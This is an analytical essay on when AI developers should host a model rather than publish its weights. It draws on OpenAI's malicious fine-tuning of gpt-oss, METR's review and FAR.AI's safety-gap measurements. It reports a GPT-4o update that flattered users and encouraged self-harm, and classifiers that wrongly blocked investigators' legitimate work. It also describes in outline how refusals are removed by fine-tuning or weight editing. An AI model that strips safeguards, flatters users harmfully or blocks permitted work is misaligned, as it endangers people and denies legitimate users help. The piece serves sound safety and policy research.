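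Blocking everything that looks dangerous also blocks legitimate work. CBS News reports that when Hugging Face investigated a break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026, safeguards on advanced Claude models misclassified its work as an attack and blocked it. The investigators used open-weight models instead. Vetted access reduces this problem, since a company can keep strict classifiers on the public version and relax them for people whose work it has checked. But the safeguard then depends partly on those checks, and someone with a false identity or a stolen key may get a version with far fewer restrictions.

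### How protection can fail while a model stays hosted

Customers who fine-tune a hosted model through an API can weaken its refusals, just as people do with downloaded models. The UK AI Security Institute warns that such access may create weaknesses that are difficult to fix. The developer still has some control because it can inspect the training examples, keep its classifiers running alongside the modified model, and close the account. A developer that offers fine-tuning without these checks moves its hosted service much closer to open release.

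If someone steals a model's weights, the host loses control as completely as if it had published them. The harm may spread less widely than after publication, since a government that steals a model has good reason to keep it secret, but a thief could also post the weights online. A threshold for hosted models therefore relies on the developer being able to protect its servers from the most likely attackers, and more dangerous models will probably attract more capable thieves.

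A competitor may not need a model's weights, because it can train its own model on the other model's answers, a practice called distillation. Anthropic accuses seven Chinese companies of doing this covertly with Claude, and counts more than 151 million exchanges by Alibaba alone between May and July 2026. A model trained this way gains some of Claude's abilities without its safeguards. In Anthropic's research, such a model could gain dangerous skills in biology or hacking even when the copied conversations contained little about those subjects. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and outsiders cannot easily check its figures. If Anthropic is right, however, abilities that a company keeps behind strong safeguards can reappear in a model whose weights anyone can download.

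### Why the gap depends on the host

Defenders of open models object that closed models are not secure either, and researchers still find ways past the safeguards of leading models. A hosted model can therefore cause harm too, so not every danger of an open model is added by releasing it openly.

Despite this objection, the two forms of release still differ, because a safeguard can prevent harm without stopping everyone. If an expert needs 7 hours to find a jailbreak, many people with less skill or patience will fail. The developer may also fix the weakness after learning of it.

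The objection is much stronger against a host like Z.ai at the time of GLM-5.2. As with Kimi K3, publishing the weights removed little protection, so such a company's hosted and open thresholds should be close together. It should bring them together by lowering the hosted threshold, because poor safeguards are a reason to stop hosting dangerous models until the safeguards improve, not to publish more dangerous ones.

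The right gap between the thresholds for open release and hosted deployment can also differ by subject within the same company. Anthropic's classifiers restricted a bird flu researcher to its weakest models, while hackers carried out long campaigns with its ordinary models. For those ordinary models, the company's safeguards would support a wider gap for biological weapons than for cyberattacks.

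Even strong safeguards protect people for only a limited time, because other developers eventually produce models with the same abilities and may publish them. The UK AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that open models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models in hacking. During those months, hospitals, software companies and governments can use the hosted models to find and repair weaknesses before attackers can download similar tools. Weak safeguards leave defenders less time, because attackers can use the hosted model from the day it goes online.

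## Why equal tolerance for risk gives unequal capability thresholds

A developer can apply one limit on expected harm to everything it releases and still need a lower capability threshold for publishing a model than for hosting it. The argument has four premises:

1. The developer accepts the same amount of expected harm from a published model as from a hosted one.
2. A more capable model could do more harm if nobody took precautions.
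3. Safeguards on a hosted model prevent part of that harm.
4. After publication, safeguards prevent less of the harm, and more people can use the model for longer.

A published model therefore reaches the limit at a lower capability than a hosted one. The premise of equal tolerance is a choice, but the other three premises are empirical claims. If one of them is false for some model or kind of harm, the argument for two thresholds fails in that case.

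Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) apply similar reasoning to hosted models in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. They imagine a developer with a single limit on expected harm and a model that would exceed it without safeguards. To release the model, the developer must show that safeguards reduce its risk to that of a less capable model without them. Conversely, a developer that gives up the safeguards can release only the less capable model. Tse and colleagues draw this conclusion for open weights, arguing that developers should treat an open-weight model as crossing a threshold at a lower level of ability than a hosted model.

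### How well the premises hold

In the claim that harm rises with capability, "capability" has to mean skill at a particular dangerous task, because a model can improve at translation without becoming more dangerous. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes a March 2026 trial in which novices did biosecurity knowledge tasks. Those who could use several leading AI models were about four times as accurate as those who had only internet search. This only partly supports the claim, because the trial tested knowledge, not laboratory work, and compared having AI models with having none.

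The evidence that hosting prevents harm varies by company. Some models took experts hours to jailbreak, while one refused none of the requests in SaferAI's tests. If a company's safeguards do nothing, the third premise is false and the two thresholds are the same.

Evidence for the fourth premise is stronger on safeguards than on exposure. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of its hosted models, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month.

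Publishing a model doesn't always mean that more people use it, however. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised AI chips for running Kimi K3, as Commey (2026) notes in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, so few people can run it themselves. An old model may also become less dangerous as defenders adapt to it. But the argument still holds if the same number of people use a published model for the same length of time as a hosted one, as long as fewer safeguards restrict them.

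### A formula for the gap

A simple model illustrates how far apart the thresholds would be. Its inputs are invented, and nobody has measured most of the quantities in it.

Let c be a model's capability, counted in months of progress, so that a model 12 months ahead of another is as much better as a typical year of development would make it. Let H(c) be the harm a model of that capability would do without safeguards, and suppose this harm doubles every d months. The other inputs are:

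- r, the share of the harm that gets past the safeguards on a hosted model;
- q, the share that gets past the durable safeguards in a published model, with q = 1 if there are none;
- a, the extra exposure from publishing, with a = 2 if twice as many people use the model or the same number use it for twice as long.

The hosted model's expected harm is r × H(c), and the published model's is a × q × H(c). If the developer sets both equal to the same limit, the distance between the two thresholds is:

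gap = d × log2(a × q / r)

The logarithm is the number of times harm doubles. If publishing a model would leave eight times as much harm as hosting it, the developer has to go back three doublings, or 3 × d months, to find a model it can publish. The table assumes that harm doubles every 4 months.

| Harm remaining when hosted (r) | Harm remaining when published (a × q) | Gap between the thresholds |
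|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | About 13 months |
| 0.1 | 2 | About 17 months |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | About 6 months |
| 0.5 | 1 | 4 months |
| 1 | 1 | None |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | About 3 months in the other direction |

With a gap of 13 months, a developer whose newest model is just safe enough to host could publish a model about as capable as its best from 13 months earlier. In the last row, a developer hosts its full model behind weak safeguards and publishes a version with most of the dangerous knowledge durably removed. The published version could then safely be the more capable one.

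The limit on harm does not appear in the formula. A cautious developer and a bold one would set their thresholds at different levels, but if their safeguards were equally good, both would have the same gap between the threshold for hosting and the threshold for publishing. People who disagree about how much risk society should accept could therefore still agree on the gap.

The result depends heavily on r. If hosted safeguards let through between 5 and 20 percent of the harm, the gap could be from 9 to 17 months, even if every other input is known exactly. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, advise developers to leave a safety margin for this kind of uncertainty by stopping some distance before the level they consider unacceptable.

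Commey's paper, a mathematical comparison of hosted and open release, provides another set of inputs. It covers opportunistic attackers, who misuse a model mainly because it is easy to get. In its baseline case, hosting leaves 4 percent of the misuse that would follow publication with minimal safeguards, and publication with ordinary removable safeguards leaves 38 percent. Putting r = 0.04 and q = 0.38 into the formula again gives a gap of 13 months, but the match is a coincidence, because Commey chose the figures to illustrate the mathematics and did not measure them.

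### What it means for harm to get past a safeguard

The share r can differ from the share of jailbreak attempts that succeed, because a safeguard that experts can break may still prevent much of the harm.

Clymer and colleagues show how to estimate this. They calculate the expected harm per year as

N × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where N is the number of people who seriously attempt an attack in a year and D is the damage from a successful one. The function f(t) describes how long people are willing to keep working, and p(t) is the chance of success after working for a time t. The integral averages that chance over everyone who tries. A model without safeguards raises p(t), because it saves people time. Safeguards take back some of the time saved, since users have to find jailbreaks and replace banned accounts.

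Suppose an attacker needs 10 weeks with an unprotected model, and getting past the safeguards takes another 5. If half of the people who would have worked for 10 weeks give up before week 15, the safeguards prevent about half of the harm, even though everyone who persists gets through. In the formula for the gap, r would be about 0.5.

To estimate the extra time, Clymer and colleagues propose paying skilled testers to attack the safeguards and recording how many harmful requests they get answered per hour. They also simulate a sudden failure, in which someone discovers a universal jailbreak that gives every user the help of an unprotected model. With their example settings, the yearly risk takes three months to exceed the developer's limit, because a serious attempt takes a novice a long time. The imagined developer has promised to respond within one month, so it can repair the safeguard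 or restrict access in time. The researchers call this a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, but it shows why r should include the developer's ability to respond, which the developer loses when it publishes the weights.

For most published models, q is probably close to 1. Research reviewed in the November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* found that attackers can reverse safeguards by fine-tuning a model on fewer than 100 examples. Casper and colleagues add that enough further training can undo any safeguard, so a durable one can at most increase the work required of the first person to remove it.

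The formula also treats r as fixed, though it probably changes as models improve. Tse and colleagues cite *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) for evidence that removing safeguards increases dangerous ability more in larger models. If a host's safeguards keep up, they prevent a growing share of the possible harm, and the gap between the two thresholds widens. But more dangerous models may attract more skilled attackers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that attackers may also study an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones. A developer that openly releases a model similar to its hosted one could therefore weaken the hosted model's safeguards.

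### When harm depends on one ability

The formula assumes that harm grows steadily, but it might jump. Tse and colleagues use the term "bottleneck capabilities" for abilities that largely determine whether someone can cause a particular harm. If an attacker can do everything except one difficult laboratory step, a model that can't help with that step adds little danger, however good it is at the rest.

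Suppose a developer's limit is 10 units of expected harm. Without safeguards, a model below the bottleneck would cause 1 unit and a model above it would cause 100. If hosted safeguards let 5 percent of the harm through, a model above the bottleneck would cause 5 units when hosted and 100 when published, so the developer may host it but not publish it. The developer may host or publish a model below the bottleneck.

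The two capability thresholds are then nearly the same, but the developer's options differ when a model reaches them. The developer can add safeguards and continue hosting the model, but it has to stop publishing. If the hosted safeguards let through half of the harm, the hosted model causes 50 units of harm and the developer has to stop hosting as well.

The steady-growth formula also implies that the faster harm rises, the less capability a developer has to give up to bring it back below the limit, with a sudden jump as the extreme case. With r = 0.1 and no durable safeguards, the gap is 13 months if harm doubles every 4 months, but only about 7 if it doubles every 2.

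If harm does jump at the bottleneck, a rule that stops publication 13 months before it would withhold many models that pose almost no danger. A developer would still want some margin, because its tests may not show exactly where the bottleneck is, and an attacker might push a model past it with further training. But that margin should depend on how uncertain the tests are and how much capability further training can add, not on how good the hosted safeguards are.

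Whether harm rises gradually or suddenly as capability increases depends partly on how many kinds of attacker there are. Zhang describes two with different needs. The first is a graduate researcher in microbiology who works alone, has less than $1,000 and plans for several months. This person already has the scientific knowledge, so a model would help mostly with planning and practical obstacles. The second is a group of five criminals with more money and better technical skills, who want a quick profit and know little about their targets. A model would help them most by researching those targets.

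These attackers have different bottlenecks, which models may become able to overcome at different times. The formula is a reasonable approximation if thousands of attackers each lack something different, because many small jumps add up to something like a steady rise. The step is more realistic if only a few groups could cause the harm and all of them lack the same skill.

### When publishing also does good

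A developer may accept more expected harm from a published model because publishing brings benefits that hosting cannot. Tse and colleagues mention research into a model's internal workings, and use in places where sensitive data must not leave the building. If a developer accepts k times as much harm in return for such benefits, the formula becomes:

gap = d × log2(a × q / (k × r))

If harm doubles every 4 months, accepting twice the harm reduces the gap by 4 months. With r = 0.1 and no durable safeguards or extra exposure, the developer would have to accept ten times the harm to close the gap.

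Accepting more risk from open release because of its benefits drops the premise of equal tolerance, so it does not refute the argument that equal tolerance gives unequal thresholds. A developer may have good reasons to accept more risk, but it should count only the benefits that depend on publishing this particular model. Most people who want help with writing or programming can get it from a hosted service, and researchers who need access to weights can often learn a lot from an older model that is already public.

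Commey shows how much benefits can matter by adding up the good and harm from four policies: permanent hosting, early access for selected defenders followed by publication, immediate publication with removable safeguards, and immediate publication with minimal safeguards. In the baseline case, immediate publication with removable safeguards does better than permanent hosting, even though it leaves more than nine times as much opportunistic misuse. Giving defenders early access does slightly better still. These results include a penalty for the fact that nobody can recall published weights.

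Commey then tries 2,048 combinations of inputs. Permanent hosting is best in 31.5 percent of the cases where the benefits of openness are in the lowest quarter of their range, but in only 6.5 percent of those where they are in the highest quarter. These percentages depend on the ranges Commey chose, so they are not probabilities. Across all the cases, permanent hosting is best in 7.7 percent with narrow ranges and 32.3 percent with wide ones. The paper therefore cannot establish which policy is best, but it shows that a developer can choose the policy with more misuse without being careless about harm.

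### Which attackers gain from publication

A single figure for r hides large differences between attackers. Developers' safety frameworks often describe attackers vaguely. Zhang examined twelve companies' frameworks and found that some mention "terrorists" or "well-resourced" actors without further explanation. Magic, an AI company that builds programming models, instead described a malicious computer science student who spends three months and $1 million on computing. Major developers of open models, such as DeepSeek and MiniMax, have mostly published no such descriptions, although they can do the least about misuse after release.

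Zhang proposes describing attackers by six attributes: skill with AI, knowledge of the dangerous subject, organisation, equipment, money and time. Each attribute has four or five levels. Publishing weights changes how much some of these attributes matter, because a model can make up for missing knowledge and save time, though it cannot provide a laboratory.

Novices probably gain the most from open release if the model provides the knowledge they lack. A host with strong safeguards can stop many of them, because they rarely know how to find a new jailbreak and may lose their accounts while trying. On Zhang's scale, changing a model's weights takes the fourth of five levels of AI skill, while running a model on one's own equipment takes only the second. Once an expert has shared a modified copy, a novice needs only the second level, or the first if an outside company offers the copy through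 a website.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, many users will lack the skill or motive to remove an open model's safeguards, but highly motivated attackers are a concern. Novices who try to misuse a model may still fail for lack of equipment or practical experience. For them, open release matters most when the model also guides them through the work and helps them correct mistakes.

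Skilled developers can remove refusals from an openly released model themselves and build the model into their own tools. They might also jailbreak a hosted model, but they would have to keep the method working while the company monitors them and fixes weaknesses. Open release therefore helps them most with long projects, and much less with a single question that one jailbreak can answer.

**Professional teams** already have ways around hosted safeguards. The operator who resold access to Claude returned within days of Anthropic's bans, so r may be fairly high for such a team. Open release still gives the team privacy and a stable model that nobody can take away. It also lets the team teach the model new skills, though this costs far more than removing refusals. Zhang puts large-scale malicious fine-tuning in the $1 million to $10 million range.

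Few terrorists could pay that much. Zhang cites a study of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000 in today's money. The people behind such plots would not train a dangerous model themselves, but they could download one if a richer group shared it. A professional team may therefore matter more as a supplier than as an attacker.

**States** usually gain the least capability from open release. They can build their own models, steal weights or obtain access through intermediaries, so hosting mostly delays them. Commey's baseline inputs imply that, one year after a developer decides not to publish, a sophisticated adversary has about a 61 percent chance of having found an adequate alternative, while an opportunistic attacker has almost no chance. These inputs are assumptions, and a poor or isolated state might have to wait much longer.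 Publication also gives a state a model it can use without leaving records at a foreign company.

The overall gap depends on how much of the harm each group could cause. Suppose novices could cause 60 percent of the harm from an unprotected model and states the other 40 percent. If hosted safeguards let through 5 percent of the harm from novices and 90 percent of the harm from states, they let through 39 percent of the total (r = 0.39). With harm doubling every 4 months and no durable safeguards, the gap is about 5 months. For novices alone, the gap would be about 17 months.

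A developer could therefore justify a small gap by counting harm done by states, which its safeguards barely affect. But if those states could do the same harm with other tools, neither form of release adds much to it. Excluding that harm from both sides of the comparison returns the gap to about 17 months.

### Why biology and cyberattacks differ

The gap also depends on the kind of harm. If a company guards its hosted models more heavily against biological misuse than against hacking, r is lower for biology. A novice also needs a long time to prepare a biological attack, so the host has more chances to notice it and respond.

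Cyberattacks can be over much sooner. Zhang cites figures from the security firm Mandiant showing that in 2025 intruders were inside a network for a median of 14 days before anyone detected them. About 42 percent of the intrusions lasted a week or less. These figures exclude the time attackers spent preparing, but they suggest that a host which takes a month to respond would often be too late. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their method works poorly when an attacker needs only a few requests or can act quickly.

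Durable safeguards may narrow the gap for biology, because filtering the training data is more promising there than for hacking. Casper and colleagues report that OpenAI's attempt at filtering with gpt-oss was ineffective, but a published model is still more likely to have a q well below 1 for biology than for cyberattacks.

Suppose harm doubles every 4 months, and hosted safeguards let through 5 percent of biological harm while a filter lets through 50 percent after publication. The gap between the hosted and open thresholds is then about 13 months. For cyberattacks, if hosted safeguards let through 40 percent and the published model has no durable safeguards, the gap is about 5 months. A filter that let through only 10 percent of biological harm would reduce the gap for biology to 4 months, making it shorter than the gap for cyberattacks.

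Exposure may matter more for cyberattacks, because an attacker can try repeatedly at low cost. According to Zhang, the UK AI Security Institute found that models succeed more often at hacking tasks when they can process more text. Commey reports the institute's estimates of the cost of a long attempt on a simulated network, using 100 million tokens, as about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, and $46 and $1.19 with the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. These are advertised prices for models of differing ability, so they do not show what a successful attack would cost. But someone who can afford many more attempts with an open model, and faces no rate limit, could do more harm with it than you would expect from its score on a single attempt.

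Defenders can use published models too, and in cybersecurity this can sometimes improve protection quickly. If defenders' work cancelled half of the harm from publication in the cyber example, the gap would shrink from about 5 months to just over 1. But finding a flaw protects nobody until someone writes, tests and installs a repair. Commey points out that attackers also have several steps to complete, including choosing a target and gaining access. Zhang notes that an attacker needs only one weakness while a defender has to cover them all, and cites an early poll of experts suggesting that attackers may have a short-term advantage.

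Society can also become better prepared. Tse and colleagues give the example of companies that make DNA to order, which could be required to check orders for dangerous sequences. If such checks stopped more attackers, the same model might do little enough harm to publish. Better preparation would let a developer raise both thresholds, but it would bring them closer together only if it prevented a larger share of the harm from published models than from hosted ones.

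## Testing the model as released or as an attacker could make it

A developer could keep one threshold for both hosted and open release and change the test, instead of lowering the threshold for open release. The developer would judge a hosted model with its safeguards on, and an open-weight model by its worst-case capability, the most a capable attacker could get from the model after modifying its weights.

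Developers can take safeguards into account when they judge a hosted model, as Meta did with its Muse Wonder models. Meta could not rule out that the models would reach its high-risk level for chemical and biological threats without safeguards, but it rated the risk as moderate or lower with them (Pogorelec, 2026, *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf*). An attacker who downloads a model can remove such safeguards, so Tse and colleagues argue that developers should assess an open-weight model by what a well-resourced group could get it to do through fine-tuning.

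Test results can depend heavily on which version of a model is tested. In 2025, OpenAI gave its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b a set of long questions about creating biological threats. The version meant for release scored about zero because it refused to answer. OpenAI then trained a copy to be as dangerous as possible, and the copy scored higher than human experts.

### How OpenAI modified its own model

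OpenAI calls this method malicious fine-tuning. Before release, the developer trains its own model to be as dangerous as possible, to estimate its worst-case capability. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company used this method to find out whether an attacker could fine-tune gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models, to reach High capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. It also wanted to find out whether publishing the model would significantly advance the biological abilities available from open models.

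*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiments, which assumed an attacker with technical skill, good training software, relevant data and a computing budget of at least $1 million. This attacker could not build a comparable model from scratch but could train an existing one much further. To simulate the attacker, OpenAI's researchers used the company's most effective training methods. They kept the modified models private.

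They used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earns high scores. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, while its scores on general tests held up.

The researchers then trained the model further in each domain. For biology, the model practised using a web browser and worked on biology questions, some prepared with specialists. The researchers added exercises in finding mistakes in laboratory procedures because early results showed that the model trailed experts most at this. For cybersecurity, the model practised on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to find a hidden piece of text. It could use a browser for these too, but the researchers blocked websites that contained the solutions.

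OpenAI's framework also covers AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research. The researchers left this category out because gpt-oss was far below the High threshold and they doubted that a little more training would change that.

They compared the results with o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had rated below High. For the biology tests, they used a version of o3 that rarely refused, to approximate what someone might get by jailbreaking the public one. They also tested three open-weight models on biology: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. They jailbroke these models to get around refusals but did not fine-tune them. The comparison therefore underestimates what an attacker could do with the other open models, and probably overestimates how much gpt-oss would add.

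### What the modified model could do

The table lists the main tests. An "80th-percentile expert" scored better than about 80 percent of the experts who took the test.

| Test | What the model had to do | Expert score | Modified gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long biological threat questions | Explain steps from the first idea to release | About 20% | Above the experts, and level with other open models |
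| Tacit knowledge | Answer multiple-choice questions on know-how that is rarely written down | 63% for an 80th-percentile expert, 80% for the experts' most common answers | Between the two expert scores, and about level with o3 |
| ProtocolQA | Find mistakes in published laboratory procedures | 42% for the median expert | Below the experts and o3, slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| TroubleshootingBench | Find mistakes in unpublished procedures | 36.4% for an 80th-percentile expert | Below the experts and o3, above other open models |
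| Professional hacking challenges | Break into vulnerable programs | No human baseline | 3 percentage points below o3 |
| Simulated networks | Carry out an attack from start to finish | No human baseline | 0%, the same as o3 |

The modified model and o3 were effectively level on the tacit knowledge test, though OpenAI's accounts differ slightly on which did better. The modified model scores one point higher in the paper, but o3 scores higher in the model card, and Zhang puts o3 ahead by 1.2 points.

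SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, also tested the modified model. On four sets of biology questions, the model did about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser, but SecureBio judged o3 more reliable and thorough overall.

Malicious fine-tuning helped far more in biology than in hacking. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the biology gains to removing refusals and improving the model's use of the browser. In hacking, the original model had never refused the test challenges, and browsing helped it make progress only 4 percent of the time. The small improvement on the professional challenges was within the margin of error.

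### OpenAI's decision

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the modified model did not reach High in either domain. OpenAI also found that at least one existing open model came close to gpt-oss on most of the biology tests, so it expected releasing gpt-oss to add little to what people could already do with open models.

The second answer depended partly on timing. OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1, which the modified model generally beat. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out during the work, and OpenAI found them competitive with the modified gpt-oss. If OpenAI had finished a little earlier, the same model might have looked like a larger advance.

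OpenAI published the weights of both gpt-oss models on 5 August 2025. Wallace and colleagues write that their results contributed to the decision, though they did not aim to make the final judgement on risk.

The modified gpt-oss stayed below the High threshold, but probably not by much, because o3 was itself close to that level in biology. In July 2025, OpenAI had already begun treating another of its hosted products, ChatGPT agent, as High.

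### METR's review of the method

OpenAI asked three outside reviewers, METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang, to look for weaknesses in its method. They read an early draft of the paper, saw unpublished details of the training data, and questioned the researchers. The draft contained preliminary results for a different model, o4-mini, so the reviewers could still influence the experiments on gpt-oss.

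METR published its own account of the review. OpenAI had limited the reviewers to suggestions that the company could carry out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should publish the weights. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its account to OpenAI for approval. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a comparison between the draft and the published paper, but it says its conclusions did not change.

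METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. Several concerned ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find mistakes in published procedures. It was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the experts. A model's rating might therefore depend on it, and an error in it could matter more than one in any of the other tests.

| METR's urgent recommendation | What OpenAI did |
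|---|---|
| Check that ProtocolQA gives reliable results | Fixed a version that had overestimated performance, and retested all models |
| Train the model on tasks more like ProtocolQA | Added exercises in finding mistakes in procedures |
| Show how scores change with more computing power at the time of use | Published the results for one evaluation |
| State what resources the imagined attacker has | Described the attacker's skills, data and budget |
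| Separate refusals from lack of ability | Reported results for a version trained only to stop refusing |
| Publish clear criteria for a High rating | Explained why it used ProtocolQA, but did not publish the criteria |

METR counts the first five as implemented and the last as partly addressed. It notes that OpenAI claimed to have adopted nine of METR's 17 recommendations, but METR counts eight. OpenAI reports acting on 11 of the 22 recommendations from all three reviewers, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers called urgent.

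OpenAI also explained why it rejected three urgent suggestions. One reviewer wanted the model to make several attempts at every test and submit its best answer. OpenAI had done this in some experiments and expected little benefit from doing it in all of them. The second suggestion was to drop ProtocolQA from the criteria for a High rating because it represents real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI kept the test, arguing that removing it would leave a major gap. The third was to further compare refusals in open and closed models, which OpenAI thought would reveal little.

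The missing criteria are the most serious weakness METR found. OpenAI told METR that it had set thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but did not share them or its reasons for choosing them. Outsiders can check how the modified model compared with o3 and with human experts, but they therefore cannot tell how close it came to High, or whether OpenAI would have withheld the weights if the model had scored a few points more.

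### How the difference grows with model size

OpenAI's study examined one model closely. In 2025, researchers at FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation, compared many models of different sizes and published the software they used. Their paper, *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, defines the safety gap as the difference in a model's dangerous capability with and without its safeguards.

Measuring this directly would take a set of dangerous questions with correct answers, which would itself be dangerous to publish. The researchers instead measured two things separately. They recorded how often a model answered open-ended questions about weapons and cyberattacks, without checking whether the answers were right. They then measured its accuracy on harmless multiple-choice questions that test related knowledge. Multiplying the two gave an estimate of what they call effective dangerous capability:

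effective dangerous capability = share of dangerous requests answered × accuracy on related questions

Researchers tested Meta's Llama 3 models, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion. They removed the safeguards by fine-tuning and, for all but the largest Llama model, also by editing the weights directly to suppress refusals.

Most of the original Llama models answered fewer than 5 percent of the dangerous biology questions. With the safeguards removed, some answered as many as 95 percent. Their accuracy on the related questions barely changed, so the safeguards had hidden the models' knowledge without removing it. Accuracy rose with size, from about 55 percent for the smallest model to about 85 percent for the largest.

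Suppose a small and a large model have these accuracies, and each answers 5 percent of dangerous requests with its safeguards in place and 95 percent without them. Their estimated capabilities are about 0.03 and 0.04 with safeguards, and 0.52 and 0.81 without. A developer that tested only the original versions would see almost no difference between the two models, even though the larger one would give an attacker much more accurate help.

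The Qwen models showed the same pattern. But the estimate is crude, so its growth with model size is more informative than any single figure. A model that is good at harmless multiple-choice questions may be worse at answering dangerous ones in detail. Guessing also inflates the estimate. With four possible answers, a model that knew nothing but answered 95 percent of dangerous requests would still score about 0.24.

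Fine-tuning the models to remove their safeguards typically lowered the quality of their answers to harmless questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, though larger models lost less. Directly editing the weights to remove the safeguards caused almost no loss. A developer that tries only one method could therefore underestimate what an attacker would get from the model.

The FAR.AI researchers removed safeguards but, unlike OpenAI, did not try to teach the models new dangerous skills. Their results are strong evidence against testing only the version that refuses harmful requests, but do not show how much more dangerous a model could become with further training.

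### When a worst-case test amounts to a lower threshold

A worst-case test can have the same effect as a lower threshold for the unmodified model. Let T be the score at which a model becomes too dangerous to publish. Let s be the score of the model before the developer modifies it, and u the number of points that modification adds. The developer may publish if

s + u < T

which is the same as

s < T − u

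If the limit is 60 points and modification adds 10, the developer has to stop publishing when the unmodified model reaches 50. The developer can set the threshold at 60 for the modified model or 50 for the original, and the decisions will be the same as long as modification adds 10 points to every model.

Testing a model as released and testing it as an attacker could modify it lead to different decisions when some models gain more from modification than others. A model that scores 52 as released and 55 after modification passes the worst-case test, but a fixed limit of 50 on the original score would block it. A model that scores 48 as released would pass that limit, even though an attacker could raise its score to 63, which fails the worst-case test. Testing each modified model avoids both mistakes, but it costs much more than giving the original a standard set of questions.

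The value of u also depends on how the developer tests the original. If the original refuses dangerous questions, u includes everything the refusals hid. If the developer has already removed the refusals, as OpenAI does when it tests hosted models, u includes only what further training adds. In the hacking tests on gpt-oss, u was close to zero by either measure, so a worst-case test would hardly have lowered the threshold. In the biology tests, u was large when measured from the version that refused and smaller when measured from the version without refusals.

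Tse and colleagues recommend both a worst-case test and a lower threshold for the model as released. A developer that combines them has to avoid counting the same danger twice. If it lowers the threshold from 60 to 50 to allow for fine-tuning, and then requires the fine-tuned model to score below 50, it has allowed for fine-tuning twice. Lowering the threshold for the fine-tuned model needs a separate reason, such as the number of people who will get access or doubts about how well the test imitates an attacker.

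The two thresholds can work together if the lower one determines which models need the expensive test. In the example, a developer could fine-tune any model that scores above 40 and release the original if the fine-tuned version stays below 60. A score above 40 would then be an early warning and would not by itself prevent release. The lower threshold would still have to be low enough to catch models that improve unusually much with further training.

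A worst-case test measures capability more realistically, but it does not replace the protection hosting provides, so a developer may still be able to host a model whose weights it must withhold.

### Why later attackers may do better

A developer's attempt to make its model dangerous shows only what its staff managed with the time and tools they had. A later attacker may get more from the same weights. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training material was limited and their supporting software was simple. They also did not try restoring the dangerous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

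The hacking results show why supporting software matters. Most of the model's failures came from general weaknesses with long tasks. It wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools and abandoned promising approaches too early. Better software could correct some of these weaknesses without changing the weights, for example by tracking progress or dividing the work among several copies of the model. Wallace and colleagues cite earlier research in which such systems improved performance.

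Attackers can also attempt the same task many times. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75 percent of the professional hacking challenges. They thought this might be practical for a well-funded group privately searching public code for flaws, but that so many attempts would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system. As computing becomes cheaper, more people will be able to afford such a private search.

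Tse and colleagues recommend testing again whenever a developer makes an important change to its training methods, the model's tools or the form of release. This can catch new dangers before the next release, but it offers little protection against improvements that other people make to a model that is already public. A developer that publishes weights is therefore also making a prediction about future tools and attackers.

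A worst-case test can also overestimate the danger. OpenAI assumed an attacker with far more money and skill than most people who would misuse a model, and with access to OpenAI's own training system. This is reasonable if a group with these resources would share its modified model. Otherwise, ordinary attackers will have only the weaker versions they can make or find.

High scores do not prove that a model could help someone complete an attack. Most of OpenAI's biology tests used harmless questions about skills that an attacker would also need, and none involved laboratory work. Steph Guerra, who leads research on AI and biotechnology at the policy institute RAND, says that getting information is one small step towards a biological attack. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), she adds that testing the risk from start to finish is very hard, so researchers have to rely on tests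 that each cover only part of it.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) endorses testing open-weight models under malicious fine-tuning, but also states that nobody yet knows how to estimate their worst-case behaviour rigorously. Until someone does, a developer has good reason to withhold a model whose modified version falls only slightly below the threshold.

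### Tests by other developers and outside researchers

The FAR.AI researchers found little evidence of similar tests in what other companies had published by mid-2025. Meta reported that it had assessed its Llama models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, but gave neither the methods nor the results. Alibaba published a short safety evaluation of Qwen 2.5, apparently with the model's safeguards intact. DeepSeek reported no safety evaluations for R1. Casper and colleagues likewise found that most technical reports on leading open-weight models included no tests of modified versions. Companies may have run unpublished tests, but outsiders cannot use those to judge a release.

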